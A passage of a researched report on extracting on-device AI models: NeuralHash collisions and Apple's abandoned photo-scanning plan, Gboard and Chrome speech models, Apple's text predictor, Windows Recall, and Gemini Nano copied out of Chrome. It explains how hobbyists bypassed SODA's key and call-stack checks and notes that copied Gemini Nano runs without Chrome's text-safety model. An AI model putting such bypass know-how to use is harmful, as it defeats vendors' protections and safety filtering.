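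It is harder to judge how well the second hash would have worked. On 18 August, Dwyer ran Cornelius's two images through CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to words. According to Roboflow, the words closest to the photograph included "dog" and common dog names such as "max" and "duke", while those closest to the pattern included "generated", "computed" and "gray". CLIP distinguished the two images, but Cornelius had not tried to defeat it, and the test covered only one pair. The next day, Dwyer wrote that nobody yet knew how hard it would be to make an image that got past both hashes and also looked genuine to a human reviewer.

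Rescorla pointed out that two images with the same NeuralHash had to be unlikely to match under the second hash as well. He guessed that Apple had used a similar structure with different features, and he suggested that the company publish statistics on how often the two hashes were wrong together. But the second hash ran only on Apple's servers, so an attacker would have had neither its weights nor its outputs and could not have repeated what Cornelius did with NeuralHash.

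Apple's staff would look at the small copies before reporting anyone. Apple was not allowed to possess the original abuse images, so the staff could not compare the copies with them and would judge only whether the copies showed abuse. They would therefore reject pictures of kittens. Nicholas Weaver, another security researcher whom Motherboard interviewed, thought forgers could at most "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out. Rescorla also expected reviewers to prevent most false reports to the police, but thought review would work poorly if the number of pictures became very large.

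Hector Martin, a developer known for bringing Linux to Apple's newer Macs, described a more alarming possibility, in which the police send someone more than 30 forged images to give Apple access to that person's data, and then demand the data from Apple. But under Apple's design, the company could have decrypted only copies of the matching pictures, so it would have obtained only the forgeries. In any case, Apple could already read photographs in iCloud in 2021 and hand them over under a court order.

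A forger also has to know at least one hash on Apple's encrypted list. The extraction weakened this safeguard because anyone who already had a known abuse image could now compute its hash and use it as a target. Rescorla expected at least some hashes to leak this way. The attacker would still have to guess that the image was on the list, make more than 30 forgeries and get them into the victim's photo library.

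Rescorla concluded that the collision did not "materially" change the situation. Forgery and evasion had always been possible for anyone who knew the algorithm, and he had assumed that attackers would eventually learn it. Apple had countermeasures against forgery, though they were imperfect. He was not sure that Apple had any against evasion, but the design did not depend on them, because a person who wanted to avoid the system could turn off iCloud Photos and the phone would not hash any pictures.

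Schneier took the opposite view in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier on Security, 2021), arguing that Apple had considered the cryptography but not "the adversarial context of the system as a whole". This criticism is too strong when applied to forgery, because Apple discussed adversarial images in its review of 13 August and explained which safeguards should stop them. It fits evasion better, because Apple described a system that would catch people who made no effort to hide.

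Rescorla had the better argument on the narrow question of whether someone could use a collision to have an innocent person reported. But the extraction showed that Apple's first matching step was easy to fool. The remaining protection against forgery came mostly from a private hash and Apple's own reviewers, neither of which outsiders could inspect. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel regard this as a lasting difficulty. A hash function that runs on people's own devices cannot stay secret, and they consider it an open problem to design one that withstands attackers who know how it works.

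### The delay and the end of the plan

Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021, 29 days after announcing it and 16 days after news of the extraction. According to PBS's *Apple delays plan to scan iPhones for child sex abuse images* (2021), Apple said it needed more time to refine the system. It attributed the decision to feedback from "customers, advocacy groups, researchers, and others" and promised to collect more over the coming months. The statement did not mention NeuralHash or collisions.

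Opposition had begun well before anyone published the model. Reuters reported on 13 August that Apple employees had posted more than 800 messages about the plan in an internal chat channel, according to MacTech's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple regarding child sexual abuse material on iCloud* (2026). Many of the employees feared that repressive governments would use the system to search for other material. By early September, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected more than 25,000 signatures against the plan. Nearly 100 policy and rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, had also asked Apple to abandon it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Apple delays plans to roll out child sexual abuse detection after privacy concerns raised* (2021).

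The campaign's main argument did not depend on how well NeuralHash worked, because even an error-free hash would match political images as reliably as abuse images if someone put them on the list. Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton researcher who had helped develop a similar system, warned with his colleagues that a service using their system could swap in another database without its users knowing. He wrote of Apple's system, "The problem is, we understand exactly how it works".

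Apple planned to address this too, by including only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organizations under different governments. It would also give every user the same encrypted list and publish a fingerprint of it so that people could check that their phones had the right one. These measures did not depend on keeping NeuralHash secret, so the extraction did not affect them.

The extraction probably played a modest part in Apple's decision to delay. It made a predicted weakness visible to anyone, and Apple had to explain itself to reporters again. The "researchers" in Apple's statement may include people who had studied the extracted model. But Apple had already faced two weeks of protest over surveillance, and nothing it has said publicly about the delay singles out the extraction.

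In December 2022, Apple abandoned the plan and told Wired that it would instead invest in Communication Safety, a feature that warns children about sexually explicit pictures. Gizmodo quotes the company's explanation: "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". On the same day, Apple announced new iCloud security features, including an option to encrypt stored photographs so that Apple could not read them.

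Apple explained its decision more fully in 2023, after a child-safety group asked about it. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that the company had decided against its "hybrid client-server approach" (TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023); CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) summarizes some of his reasons. Scanning could create "new threat vectors for data thieves to find and exploit". It could also lead to bulk surveillance and to demands for searches of other encrypted messaging systems. These objections would apply even to a hash without collisions. They also closely resembled arguments that critics had made in August 2021, which Apple tried to rebut at the time.

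In 2024, people whose childhood abuse images had circulated on iCloud sued Apple on behalf of a proposed class of 2,680 people, arguing in part that it had announced NeuralHash and then failed to use it. Apple replied in court filings that it had chosen other methods to avoid risks to users' security and privacy. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*. She ruled that federal law protected Apple from liability for what its users stored and did not require it to search for such material. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they were considering an appeal.

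### NeuralHash after the plan ended

Apple did not remove the model. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took their copy from iOS 16.2, which Apple released in December 2022, within a week of abandoning the plan. They write that NeuralHash remains on all Apple devices and that Apple has not said what its current purpose is.

The newer version on Macs, which arrived about a year after the plan ended, uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel knew of nobody who had reverse engineered it. They ran it with *nhcalc*, which gave them hashes but no gradients.

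## Keyboard, speech and Windows models taken from operating systems

In March 2019, more than two years before NeuralHash was extracted, a developer known as biemster copied the weights of a speech recognizer from Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android. Hobbyists later ran Chrome's speech recognizer outside the browser, examined a text-prediction model in a test version of macOS, and started Microsoft's Recall on computers that did not qualify for it. Only the two Google cases involved taking weights out of the product.

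### Google's keyboard recognizer

Google announced the recognizer on 12 March 2019. *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer* (Schalkwyk, 2019) explains that Google's older system needed a connection to Google's servers because it searched a graph of almost 2 GB, which was too large for a phone. The new recognizer was a 450 MB neural network, which Google shrank to 80 MB partly through quantization. It worked offline, but at first only in American English and on Google's Pixel phones.

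*Reverse engineering GBoard apk to learn how to read the models* (2019) reports that biemster, who wanted offline speech recognition for home automation, had found the model by 15 March. The Gboard app contained the address of a short list on Google's servers, and the list pointed to an 82 MB archive. Downloading the archive did not require a Pixel phone.

Gboard's model files would not open in TensorFlow Lite, the Google software that Gboard uses to run its models. *Android offline speech recognition natively on PC*, a series of project notes by biemster, compares them with normal TensorFlow Lite files. A normal file has the characters "TFL3" near its start, while Gboard's files had "N\V)" there. Gboard's files were also full of bytes with one particular value where normal files have zeros.

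Google had disguised the files with XOR, an operation that compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It had combined every byte with the same fixed byte. This is what happened to the letter T:

01010100 XOR 00011010 = 01001110, the code for N

XORing a zero with the fixed byte gives the fixed byte, so every run of zeros in the original file revealed the key. Applying XOR again with the same byte restores the file. On 21 March, nine days after Google's announcement, biemster published the method.

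How long the model had been on devices before it was copied is less certain. The name of Google's list includes the date 12 October 2018. If phones could download the model from that day, it had been available for 160 days.

Getting text out of the copied weights was much harder than undoing the disguise. The archive contained several networks, and biemster had to work out how they fitted together. The notes and Google's announcement suggest the following sequence:

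1. Every 10 milliseconds, the program takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound and measures its energy in 80 frequency bands.
2. It joins three slices into a list of 240 numbers and passes them to a first encoder, a network that summarizes the sound.
3. Two successive outputs of the first encoder go into a second encoder, which produces 640 numbers.
4. A prediction network turns the text recognized so far into another 640 numbers.
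5. A joint network combines the two sets, and a final step gives a probability for each of 128 symbols, such as letters and punctuation marks. The result goes back to step 4 to help predict the next symbol.

The networks cover only steps 2 to 5. Gboard's own program code performed step 1, and biemster had to guess some of the details because the configuration file in the archive didn't make them all clear. In the first full test, on 22 March, the prediction network produced no valid numbers, and fixing that did not yield text. A few days later biemster recovered the table of 128 symbols from a file containing the phrase "We love Marisa", which marks the file format of an open-source library. Other people worked out how to scale the inputs and got a smaller network, which detects whether somebody is speaking, to run well. But the project's task list still marks connecting the networks as in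 progress. NeuralHash was easier to rebuild because its input needed much less preparation.

One reader of the project expected Google to respond by protecting its models better, but seven months later Google released Recorder, a transcription app for the Pixel 4, with similar models that were not disguised. The package included scripts for running them on an ordinary computer. Google therefore probably never considered the disguise in Gboard an important safeguard. Other hobbyists added models for more languages to the app. One reported that Brazilian Portuguese worked well, and another that a Russian model left out the spaces between words.

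### Live Caption outside Chrome

Chrome later supplied the missing program code. Its Live Caption feature displays captions for speech playing in the browser. The feature uses a library (a file of program code that other software can call) named SODA, for Speech On-Device API, and language packs that contain the weights. When a user turns the feature on, Chrome downloads both to the user's profile folder.

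In May 2020, biemster noticed early code for SODA in Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, and saw signs that it would use the same models as Gboard. The SODA library appeared for Windows and macOS in late November. On 15 December, biemster announced a small program that fed sound to the library and printed the recognized words. It ran the Windows library on Linux through Wine, which lets Linux run Windows software, until a reader pointed out that a Linux version existed too. Two weeks before the announcement, biemster had written a similar program, about 50 lines long, for Google's speech synthesizer from ChromeOS.

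Gboard's models also worked with the new library, so people could finally use them to transcribe speech on an ordinary computer. This was an extraction because people had taken both the weights and the library out of Chrome, although nobody had converted the weights to another format or replaced Google's code. *Google Chrome SODA Offline Speech Recognition command line client*, the program's documentation, gives instructions for copying the library from the user's own installation of Chrome.

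Google had tried to prevent other programs from using the library. In replies to people who had trouble with it, biemster explained that it requires a secret key and inspects the call stack, the record of which functions led to the current one, to check whether Chrome is calling it. Unable to work out the key, biemster altered the library to skip both checks. *libsoda_sys* (2022), another developer's package for calling the library, describes the same two protections but leaves users to alter the library themselves.

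The checks restrict who can call the library, but they do not stop anyone from copying the files. They may mainly be meant to keep Google's recognizer inside Google's own products. Ho (2024), in *Enabling ChromiumOS Dictation DLC (SODA)*, asked for help after building ChromiumOS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system. The library could not process speech without a key, and the public code did not include one. A Chromium developer replied that such internal packages belong to Google and are not available to the open-source project. A developer at Google added that SODA did not seem to be supported on ChromiumOS.

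Google continued to distribute the library and its models. By 2021, Chrome's updater offered language packs for English, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Spanish, and biemster confirmed that they worked outside the browser. Later versions of the library dropped the simple calling method that the first program used, which broke that program, but a Python version continued to work. The change therefore looks more like ordinary maintenance than a countermeasure. The project later switched to the ChromeOS library, which, according to biemster's *gasr*, can run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer.

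The best-described use is a small subtitle generator, presented in *Automatic Subtitles Thanks to SODA* (scumjr, 2023). A friend of scumjr conducted research interviews in languages such as German and French, and spent hours replaying recordings of 45 to 90 minutes. Commercial transcription services handled those languages poorly or not at all, and most would have required uploading the interviews to another company's servers. After spending several hours on free speech recognizers without success, scumjr built the generator with Google's library in 360 lines of code. It took about an hour to transcribe an hour of speech.

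### Apple's text-prediction model

On 5 June 2023, Apple announced that the iPhone's autocorrect would use a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT (NBC Bay Area, 2023). The same technology would suggest words as people typed on a Mac running Sonoma, that year's version of macOS. Jack Cook installed a test version of Sonoma to find out what the model was, and published his findings on 8 September in *A look at Apple’s new Transformer-powered predictive text model* (2023).

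Cook read the model's predictions before he found its files. He discovered that AppleSpell, the macOS spell checker, was sending the predictions to other software, and he wrote a script to intercept the messages. To use it, he had to turn off System Integrity Protection, which prevents even an administrator from interfering with many of Apple's programs. The messages included suggestions that macOS never displayed. Cook could make the model write long sentences by typing one word and repeatedly taking the top suggestion. One of these sentences began, "Today is the day of the day and the day of the week".

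Apple soon removed the unused suggestions from the messages. According to *Predictive Spy*, Cook's notes on the script, the script worked in the first test version of Sonoma but not in the seventh. Apple made the change before Cook's article appeared, so the article probably did not prompt it.

He then found what he believed to be the model in a system folder, because many of the files there were new in this version of macOS and Apple had updated the rest. One file also contained a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, or units of text, and the network's output layer had exactly 15,000 positions, as it should if the model gives each token a probability of coming next.

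The vocabulary suited a keyboard, with 100 tokens for emojis and 79 for contractions such as "couldn't". Another 105 were control symbols and other special markers, and the remaining 14,716 were ordinary words and word fragments.

Apple's model had a structure similar to that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and many of the layers had "gpt2" in their names. Apple's model had six blocks, or repeated groups of layers, and represented each token with 512 numbers, while the smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks and uses 768 numbers. Cook calculated from the layer sizes that Apple's model had about 34 million weights, compared with 117 million for the smallest GPT-2.

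A rough calculation gives the same total. A GPT-2 block has about 12 × d² weights, where d is the count of numbers per token:

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Table that turns tokens into numbers | 15,000 × 512 | 7.7 million |
| Six blocks | 6 × 12 × 512² | 18.9 million |
| Output layer | 512 × 15,000 | 7.7 million |
| Total | | 34.2 million |

GPT-2 uses one table for both the first and last of these jobs. If Apple's model did the same, it would have only about 26.6 million weights, so Apple appears to have stored two tables, judging by Cook's figure.

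Cook wrote that he had not been able to reverse engineer the model, although its files were in the same compiled format as NeuralHash's. He did not explain why. One possible obstacle is that the script used to convert NeuralHash handled an image network, and a language model has other kinds of layers. He published the script for intercepting predictions and another that lists the vocabulary, but no weights. He therefore inspected the model's files and provided a way to watch it run in place, but his work gives no figure for how long extraction takes.

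### Recall and Phi Silica on Windows

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots and lets the user search them by the text they contain or by a description of what they show. Microsoft introduced it in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs. These computers have a neural processing unit, a chip for running AI models, that can perform at least 40 trillion operations per second (3DTested's *How to try Windows 11’s Recall AI feature right now*).

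A Windows enthusiast called Albacore got Recall running without such a chip within days. Windows Central's *Windows 11 AI-powered Recall feature can run on unsupported PCs* quotes Albacore's post of 23 May about running it on an older computer with an Arm processor, the type used in most phones. Albacore thought the method should also work with Intel and AMD processors, but Microsoft had given PC makers model packages only for Arm.

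Albacore then released Amperage, a tool that turned on Recall without users having to edit Windows settings by hand, according to TechSpot's *Unofficial app enables Windows Recall on unsupported PCs*. Winaero's *The Amperage app brings Windows 11's Recall to older PCs* reports that Albacore had demonstrated Recall on an inexpensive computer with 3.4 GB of usable memory, far below Microsoft's stated minimum of 16 GB.

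Amperage required a particular version of Windows, which users with a different version had to install first. CentrumXP's *Aplikacja Amperage pozwoli uruchomić Recall na niewspieranym sprzęcie* quotes a description in which Albacore warned that older versions and newer test versions lacked the necessary components.

Amperage enabled Recall's models on computers that Microsoft had excluded from running Recall. The models still ran inside Windows as part of Recall, and Amperage did not convert their weights for use elsewhere.

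Windows also has a built-in language model, Phi Silica, which summarizes and rewrites text. No public extraction of it seems to have been reported, possibly because a similar model can already be downloaded. Microsoft describes Phi Silica as a version of Phi-3.5-mini developed for Windows 11, and it has published the weights of Phi-3.5-mini. Extracting Phi Silica would therefore mainly help someone who wanted to study Microsoft's changes. The built-in model has also become easier to access. Microsoft originally limited it to Copilot+ PCs, but the *Phi Silica transparency note* says that it is now available on other PCs.

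### Gemini Nano on Android phones

On Android phones, Gemini Nano runs in a system service called AICore. Apps send requests to the service and receive answers, so several apps can share one copy of the model without having access to its weights. In 2024, people took the copy in Chrome's folders, which was more accessible.

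## Gemini Nano copied out of Chrome in 2024

Google designed Gemini Nano, the smallest of its Gemini language models, to run on phones and other personal devices. Google's December 2023 report on the first Gemini models described two sizes of Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. Google quantized both to 4 bits per weight for use on devices.

At its I/O conference on 14 May 2024, Google (2024) announced that it would build Gemini Nano into desktop Chrome, starting with version 126. This would let web developers add AI features to their sites without worrying about server capacity or cost.

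Google first offered Gemini Nano in Chrome for experiments. *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* (Baheux, Steiner and Klepper, 2024) describes the Prompt API, a set of browser functions that lets a web page send text to the model and receive its answer. The API required a test version of Chrome, such as Canary. After the user changed two experimental settings, Chrome downloaded the model in the background.

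Applicants to the preview program had to have a project in mind, but Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024) reports that a Twitter user had found a way to use the model in Canary without joining. In practice, anyone with a suitable computer could get the file.

### An ordinary file in the user's folder

Chrome saved the model as a single file, weights.bin, in the folder where it keeps the user's data. The software developer Simon Willison found the file while waiting for the download to finish, and gave its size as about 1.7 GB (*Chrome Prompt Playground*, 2024). Users could copy it without a jailbreak, debugger or special software because the folder belonged to them.

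On 16 June 2024, a user called wave-on-discord uploaded a copy of Gemini Nano to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The upload, *gemini-nano* (wave-on-discord, 2024), contained weights.bin (1.78 GB), a manifest (182 bytes), a fingerprint (66 bytes), a configuration file (253 bytes) and a metadata folder. Chrome's downloadable components normally include small files like these so that the browser can identify the version and detect tampering. Like the seal on Apple's system volume, they do not prevent copying.

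Another user, oongaboongahacker, had posted a second copy in the repository *Gemini-Nano* by about 25 June. It has a weights.bin of the same size but none of Chrome's small files. The repository's description reads *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. A third user, adarshxs, contributed 122 lines to the description in *Update README.md*.

Hugging Face also displays a checksum (a hash of the file's bytes) for the second copy, on oongaboongahacker's *Gemini-Nano / weights.bin* page. Anyone with another weights.bin can compare checksums to find out whether the two files are identical. The matching sizes suggest that the two uploads contain the same model, but two different versions could also have the same size to three digits.

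### Weeks from announcement to upload

The upload on 16 June came 33 days after Google's announcement. It is harder to establish how long the model had been on devices by then. Chrome downloads the model separately, so the answer depends on when a test version of the browser first downloaded it.

By 1 June, according to the change log kept by Baheux and colleagues, Google's instructions named build 128.0.6545.0 as the oldest that would work. Outside developers could therefore probably get the model by that date, at least 15 days before the upload. Some may have had it earlier, since Android Authority's *Here's how to enable Gemini Nano in Chrome for offline, instant chats* (2024) says that people had already noticed the feature in Canary's version 127.

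The model component also has its own version number, 2024.06.05.2205, as *How Chrome Canary Lets You Run Gemini Nano LLM Directly* by Full-Stack Cultivation Path shows. *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, the description of a converted copy, gives the same number but mistakenly calls it a version of Canary. The number looks like a date, 5 June 2024, followed by a time. If wave-on-discord had the same version, that version was at most 11 days old when it appeared on Hugging Face.

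| Starting point | Date | Days until the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Google's announcement | 14 May | 33 |
| Google's instructions name a working build | by 1 June | at least 15 |
| Apparent date of the model version | 5 June | 11, if the version is the same |

These figures assume that the repository was public from the start. Hugging Face lets users make a private repository public later, but this one was public by 25 June, when *magic* (qwertyjack, 2024) included it in a list of models and Browsertech Digest mentioned finding an unofficial copy of the weights. A private period could therefore add at most nine days to each figure.

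People extracted NeuralHash only 13 days after Apple announced its plan to use it, although its files were harder to find and convert than Gemini Nano's. Apple's model had already been on phones for months, so people could start looking at once. Outsiders may have had to wait until around the end of May to download Gemini Nano through Chrome.

Google had also been running Gemini Nano on its Pixel 8 Pro phone since December 2023. The first public copy appeared about six months later and came from Chrome, whose version may have differed from the one on the phone.

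### Working out which size Chrome used

Google did not say in its announcement which of the two sizes Chrome would use, and Browsertech Digest could not tell. The size of the copied file is a clue. The table shows how much space each model's weights would take up at 4 and 8 bits.

| Model | At 4 bits per weight | At 8 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion weights | 0.90 GB | 1.80 GB |
| 3.25 billion weights | 1.63 GB | 3.25 GB |

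At 4 bits, the larger model fits the 1.78 GB file much better than the smaller one, which would account for only a little over half of it. The inference that the file contains the larger model depends on the 4-bit figure in Google's report, because the smaller model at 8 bits would fit even more closely.

Hobbyists' later conversions, together with Google's published model sizes, make it very likely that Chrome used the larger model. Hobbyists who unpacked the file into its separate arrays counted 3.24 billion weights, according to *Gemini Nano Safetensors*. The converted file in QuietImpostor's repository, *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors*, was 13 GB, as expected for 3.24 billion weights at 32 bits each. Both figures come from the same conversion, so they do not confirm each other.

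A 1.78 GB file provides about 4.4 bits for each of 3.24 billion weights. Slightly more than 4 bits per weight is expected for a model quantized to 4 bits, because the file also has to store scale factors, which turn the model's small whole numbers back into approximate weights, and designers often keep some sensitive parts of a network at higher precision.

### Running the copy with Google's own software

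According to the description of the second copy, the file appears to be in TensorFlow Lite format. Gboard's speech models also used that format, but Google had disguised them with XOR, which it did not do with weights.bin.

Google had not encrypted the file either. The best evidence is that the copied file ran in other software without a key. The published code for loading the model (Chromium, 2023) is weaker evidence. It maps the weights into memory as they are stored on disk, with no decryption step, but then passes them to a separate library that could in principle decrypt them.

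That software was MediaPipe, a free Google library for using AI models in apps and web pages. The description of the second copy includes a simple web page, adapted from one of Google's examples, with one box for the user's text and another for the model's answer. The page loads the copied file directly instead of using Chrome's built-in model, so it can run in browsers other than Chrome. In the Hugging Face discussion *Oh man*, BoscoTheDog linked to a report of someone running Gemini Nano in Brave, another browser.

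MediaPipe could open the file because it had much in common with Chrome internally. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* explains that the engine running Gemini Nano in Chrome also runs open models through MediaPipe. Google offered MediaPipe to developers for models whose weights anyone may download, but it worked equally well on Gemini Nano, whose weights Google had not published. The people who took Chrome's speech recognizer had to disable two checks in Google's library before it would work, but MediaPipe had no such checks.

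The version of Chromium's code described above loads the model's tokenizer from a separate file, but neither upload included such a file. Since MediaPipe could accept and produce text with only weights.bin, that file must also have contained the tokenizer.

Chromium's code can load a second model, labeled "ts" (probably for "text safety"), which scores the text as Gemini Nano produces it. The uploaded files do not seem to include this second model, so a copy running elsewhere would lack any filtering that Chrome based on its scores.

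In August 2024, *Unlocking 7B+ language models in your browser* (Mullen, 2024) described how Google had rewritten MediaPipe's code for loading models into a web page. The new code avoided several memory limits, which allowed MediaPipe to load models with more than 7 billion weights, over twice the size of Gemini Nano.

### Attempts to convert it to open formats

Many hobbyists preferred other programs, especially llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on home computers. To run Gemini Nano in llama.cpp, they had to convert the weights to a format it could read. They also needed code that performed the model's operations in the right order.

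The first step was to dequantize the weights, which means turning the stored 4-bit values back into ordinary numbers. Suppose an original weight was 0.137 and its group of weights had a scale factor of 0.05. Quantization would divide 0.137 by 0.05, round the result to 3, and store the 3. Dequantization multiplies 3 by 0.05 and gets 0.15. The converted file can store 0.15 with 32 bits, but the extra bits don't recover the original 0.137.

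A user called ethanc8 wrote a script to do this for the whole file. After more than two hours, it ran out of memory while saving the result, so ethanc8 tried again on a borrowed cloud computer. QuietImpostor completed a conversion, which took 7 hours and 20 minutes and used about 27 GB of memory, according to *Gemini Nano Safetensors*. The result was about seven times as large as Google's file but contained no additional information about the model.

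In the discussion BoscoTheDog had started, one participant called the result "fake FP32" (32-bit floating point), and another replied that it was a normal conversion to a larger format. Both were right, since the numbers occupied 32 bits but were no more precise than the 4-bit values they came from. Shrinking them again for llama.cpp could introduce further rounding errors.

The model's structure was a bigger obstacle, because QuietImpostor's files included no code for running the weights. llama.cpp already supported Gemma, Google's family of open models, and the hobbyists hoped Gemini Nano was similar enough to run as a Gemma model. In *Gemini-Nano-Gemmafied*, QuietImpostor rearranged the weights to fit Gemma's structure, added a tokenizer, and produced a 6.49 GB file in llama.cpp's format.

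QuietImpostor, in *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, describes the original conversion script as "heavily bugged" and credits the AI models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview with fixing it. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so the hobbyists were still working on the problem about three months after the first upload.

The corrected version failed too. A participant in the discussion reported that the new weights were broken and that the llama.cpp files did not work. This person thought it would be easier to add support for Gemini Nano's architecture to llama.cpp, but could not do it themselves. Someone else posted the weights in PyTorch format as a starting point for that work (*Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*).

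The extraction of Gboard's recognizer had stalled at a similar point, with the weights readable but the program that used them incomplete. But the hobbyists working on Gemini Nano had a working copy throughout, because MediaPipe ran the original file.

### Base model or instruction-tuned model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned to continue whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions as though completing a list. The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on examples of requests and good responses so that it does what the user asks.

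The first uploader initially thought Gemini Nano was a base model, warned that its answers would not be very coherent, and suggested applying an adapter. After using the model more, the uploader decided that it had received some instruction tuning, and no longer knew what the adapter was for.

wave-on-discord uploaded the adapter separately as *gemini-nano-adapter*, which lists 119 MB of weights, about 7% of the size of the main file. At 16 bits per weight, that would be about 60 million weights. The upload also has a 3.38 kB configuration file, more than 13 times the size of the main model's. The file that would normally contain a TensorFlow Lite model is empty, as one would expect of an adapter.

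The June 2024 adapter probably specialized the model for one function, as a later adapter described by Google does for proofreading. The function can't be determined from the adapter's files, but "Help me write", which drafts short texts, is a reasonable guess because it was the only Chrome feature that Google described in its announcement as already using on-device AI.

Some of the confusion may come from two meanings of "base model". Google used the term for the model to which Chrome adds adapters, while hobbyists used it for a model without instruction tuning. Gemini Nano could be a base model in Google's sense and still have been instruction-tuned.

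Gemini Nano's answers in Chrome suggest such training. *How to run Gemini Nano locally in your browser*, a tutorial from July 2024, shows it responding to a request for a poem with the beginning of one. When told to talk like a pirate, it produced a long story about a sea monster in roughly the right voice. The tutorial also shows it answering a question about the river in Paris, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt contained an earlier question and answer, and a base model could have continued the pattern.

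Chrome may also have applied an adapter before answering, in which case these examples would be weak evidence about the main file alone. The first uploader's revised opinion is more relevant because it concerned the extracted weights, but it was an informal impression with no published tests to support it.

Users who ran Gemini Nano outside Chrome also had to work out how to format a conversation. The model expects a short marker at the end of each turn, which Chrome's Prompt API added automatically to the end of a prompt. Google documented the marker, but there was no official template for a full conversation. A badly formatted prompt can make an instruction-tuned model behave like a base model.

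### What the copy was good for

Gemini Nano already worked offline in Chrome, so offline use, the most obvious attraction, did not require an extracted copy. Android Authority's tester disconnected a computer from the internet and chatted with the model in Chrome Canary. The model answered simple questions in less than a second on a mid-range PC and used about 2 GB of memory.

The copy mainly let people use the model without meeting Chrome's conditions. Baheux and colleagues specify at least 22 GB of free disk space, far more than the model needed, and 4 GB of video memory. Chrome could also take up to two days to offer the download, according to the July tutorial. People could download the file from Hugging Face immediately and keep using the same version after Chrome had replaced its own.

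Chrome also limited how much text the model could consider at once. The default was 1,024 tokens, or roughly 700 English words, although Google gave Gemini Nano's theoretical maximum as 32,000. If a prompt was too long, Chrome dropped the beginning, which might contain the user's instructions. MediaPipe lets the developer set the limit, so someone with a copy of the model could try a higher one, though its answers might not be as good at that length.

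People used the copied weights to estimate the model's size and study its structure. One participant in the Hugging Face discussion hoped to restore the ability to handle images and speech, which Google's report had described. This participant speculated that the model might produce images without the adapter, which may have been suppressing them. Nobody in the discussion demonstrated this.

Gemini Nano's answers were often poor. Google warned developers against using it for tasks with right or wrong answers, because the model "might be too small to answer correctly knowledge questions". Browsertech Digest found that it could write simple JavaScript and produce structured lists, but sometimes invented facts and often stopped before finishing. Android Authority's tester got good single-paragraph answers but no answers to open-ended requests such as writing an essay, possibly because of a fault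 in the web app used for the test.

People who wanted a small language model in 2024 also had good alternatives to Gemini Nano. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, was only slightly larger, and anyone could legally download it in formats that common programs supported. An anonymous commenter on a post about Gemini Nano by Xenova (2024), a developer at Hugging Face, called Google's model "rubbish" and recommended Phi-3-mini, though this is only one person's opinion. Even if the two models were equally good, Phi-3-mini was much easier to adapt and to build into other software.

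The converted versions attracted little interest. Hugging Face counted 7 downloads in a month for QuietImpostor's first conversion, 80 for the second and 5 for the PyTorch version. It did not track downloads of oongaboongahacker's original file, so the number of people who ran Gemini Nano outside Chrome is unknown.

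## Later versions of Gemini Nano and Google's response

People kept copying Gemini Nano as Google updated it. In about November 2024, five months after the first upload, dejanseo posted another set of Chrome's model files as *gemini_nano_v1*. The configuration file was 269 bytes, compared with 253 in wave-on-discord's copy, which suggests a different version of the model component.

dejanseo's repository also has separate tokenizer files and a 7.62 MB Windows library named optimization_guide_internal.dll. The tokenizer files may have come from Xenova, whose own repository contains a tokenizer and some settings for Gemini Nano but no weights. Chromium's public code passes the weights to a separate library, and the name suggests that this is the one. If so, someone could study it to find out how Chrome runs the model, as biemster had done with Chrome's speech library.

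On 12 January 2026, SanFengLee uploaded six files to the *gemini-nano-from-chrome* repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner has to approve. SanFengLee owned the repository but had not approved the change by June, so the files remained in a separate branch, where a casual visitor could easily miss them.

It is uncertain which version of Gemini Nano SanFengLee's files came from, because SanFengLee did not describe them. The best clue is the version Chrome was installing a few months later. The privacy researcher Alexander Hanff found version 2025.8.8.1141 on a Mac in April 2026, as he describes in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on his blog, That Privacy Guy. Gariépy found the same version on a Windows computer, as described in *Inside Chrome's / Edge's silent 4GB AI install*. If the version number begins with a date, 8 August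 2025, this version already existed in January and may be the one SanFengLee copied. It would then have been 157 days old, but its age would reveal little about how hard it was to copy, because instructions for finding the file had been public since 2024.

### What changed in the file

The model had grown since 2024, when its weights.bin file was 1.78 GB. The folder that Gariépy examined took up 4,072 MiB, or about 4.27 GB. Chrome's diagnostic page listed the model as "v3Nano".

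Hanff's list of the folder's contents includes the same kinds of small files as the 2024 copies, along with two new ones, adapter_cache.bin and encoder_cache.bin. Judging by their names, these store prepared data for adapters and for encoders, the networks that convert pictures or sound into numbers a language model can process.

Google had not made the file noticeably harder to copy. It had the same name and was still in the user's own Chrome folder. On Hanff's Mac, only the account's owner could open it. On Windows, Chrome marked it read-only, so users had to remove that setting before deleting it. The owner could still copy the file in both cases.

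There is no public sign that Google began encrypting the weights of later versions. The evidence that they are unencrypted is weaker than for the 2024 version, which people had run in other software without a key. It is also unclear whether the internal format of weights.bin stayed the same, since Google could have changed it without renaming the file.

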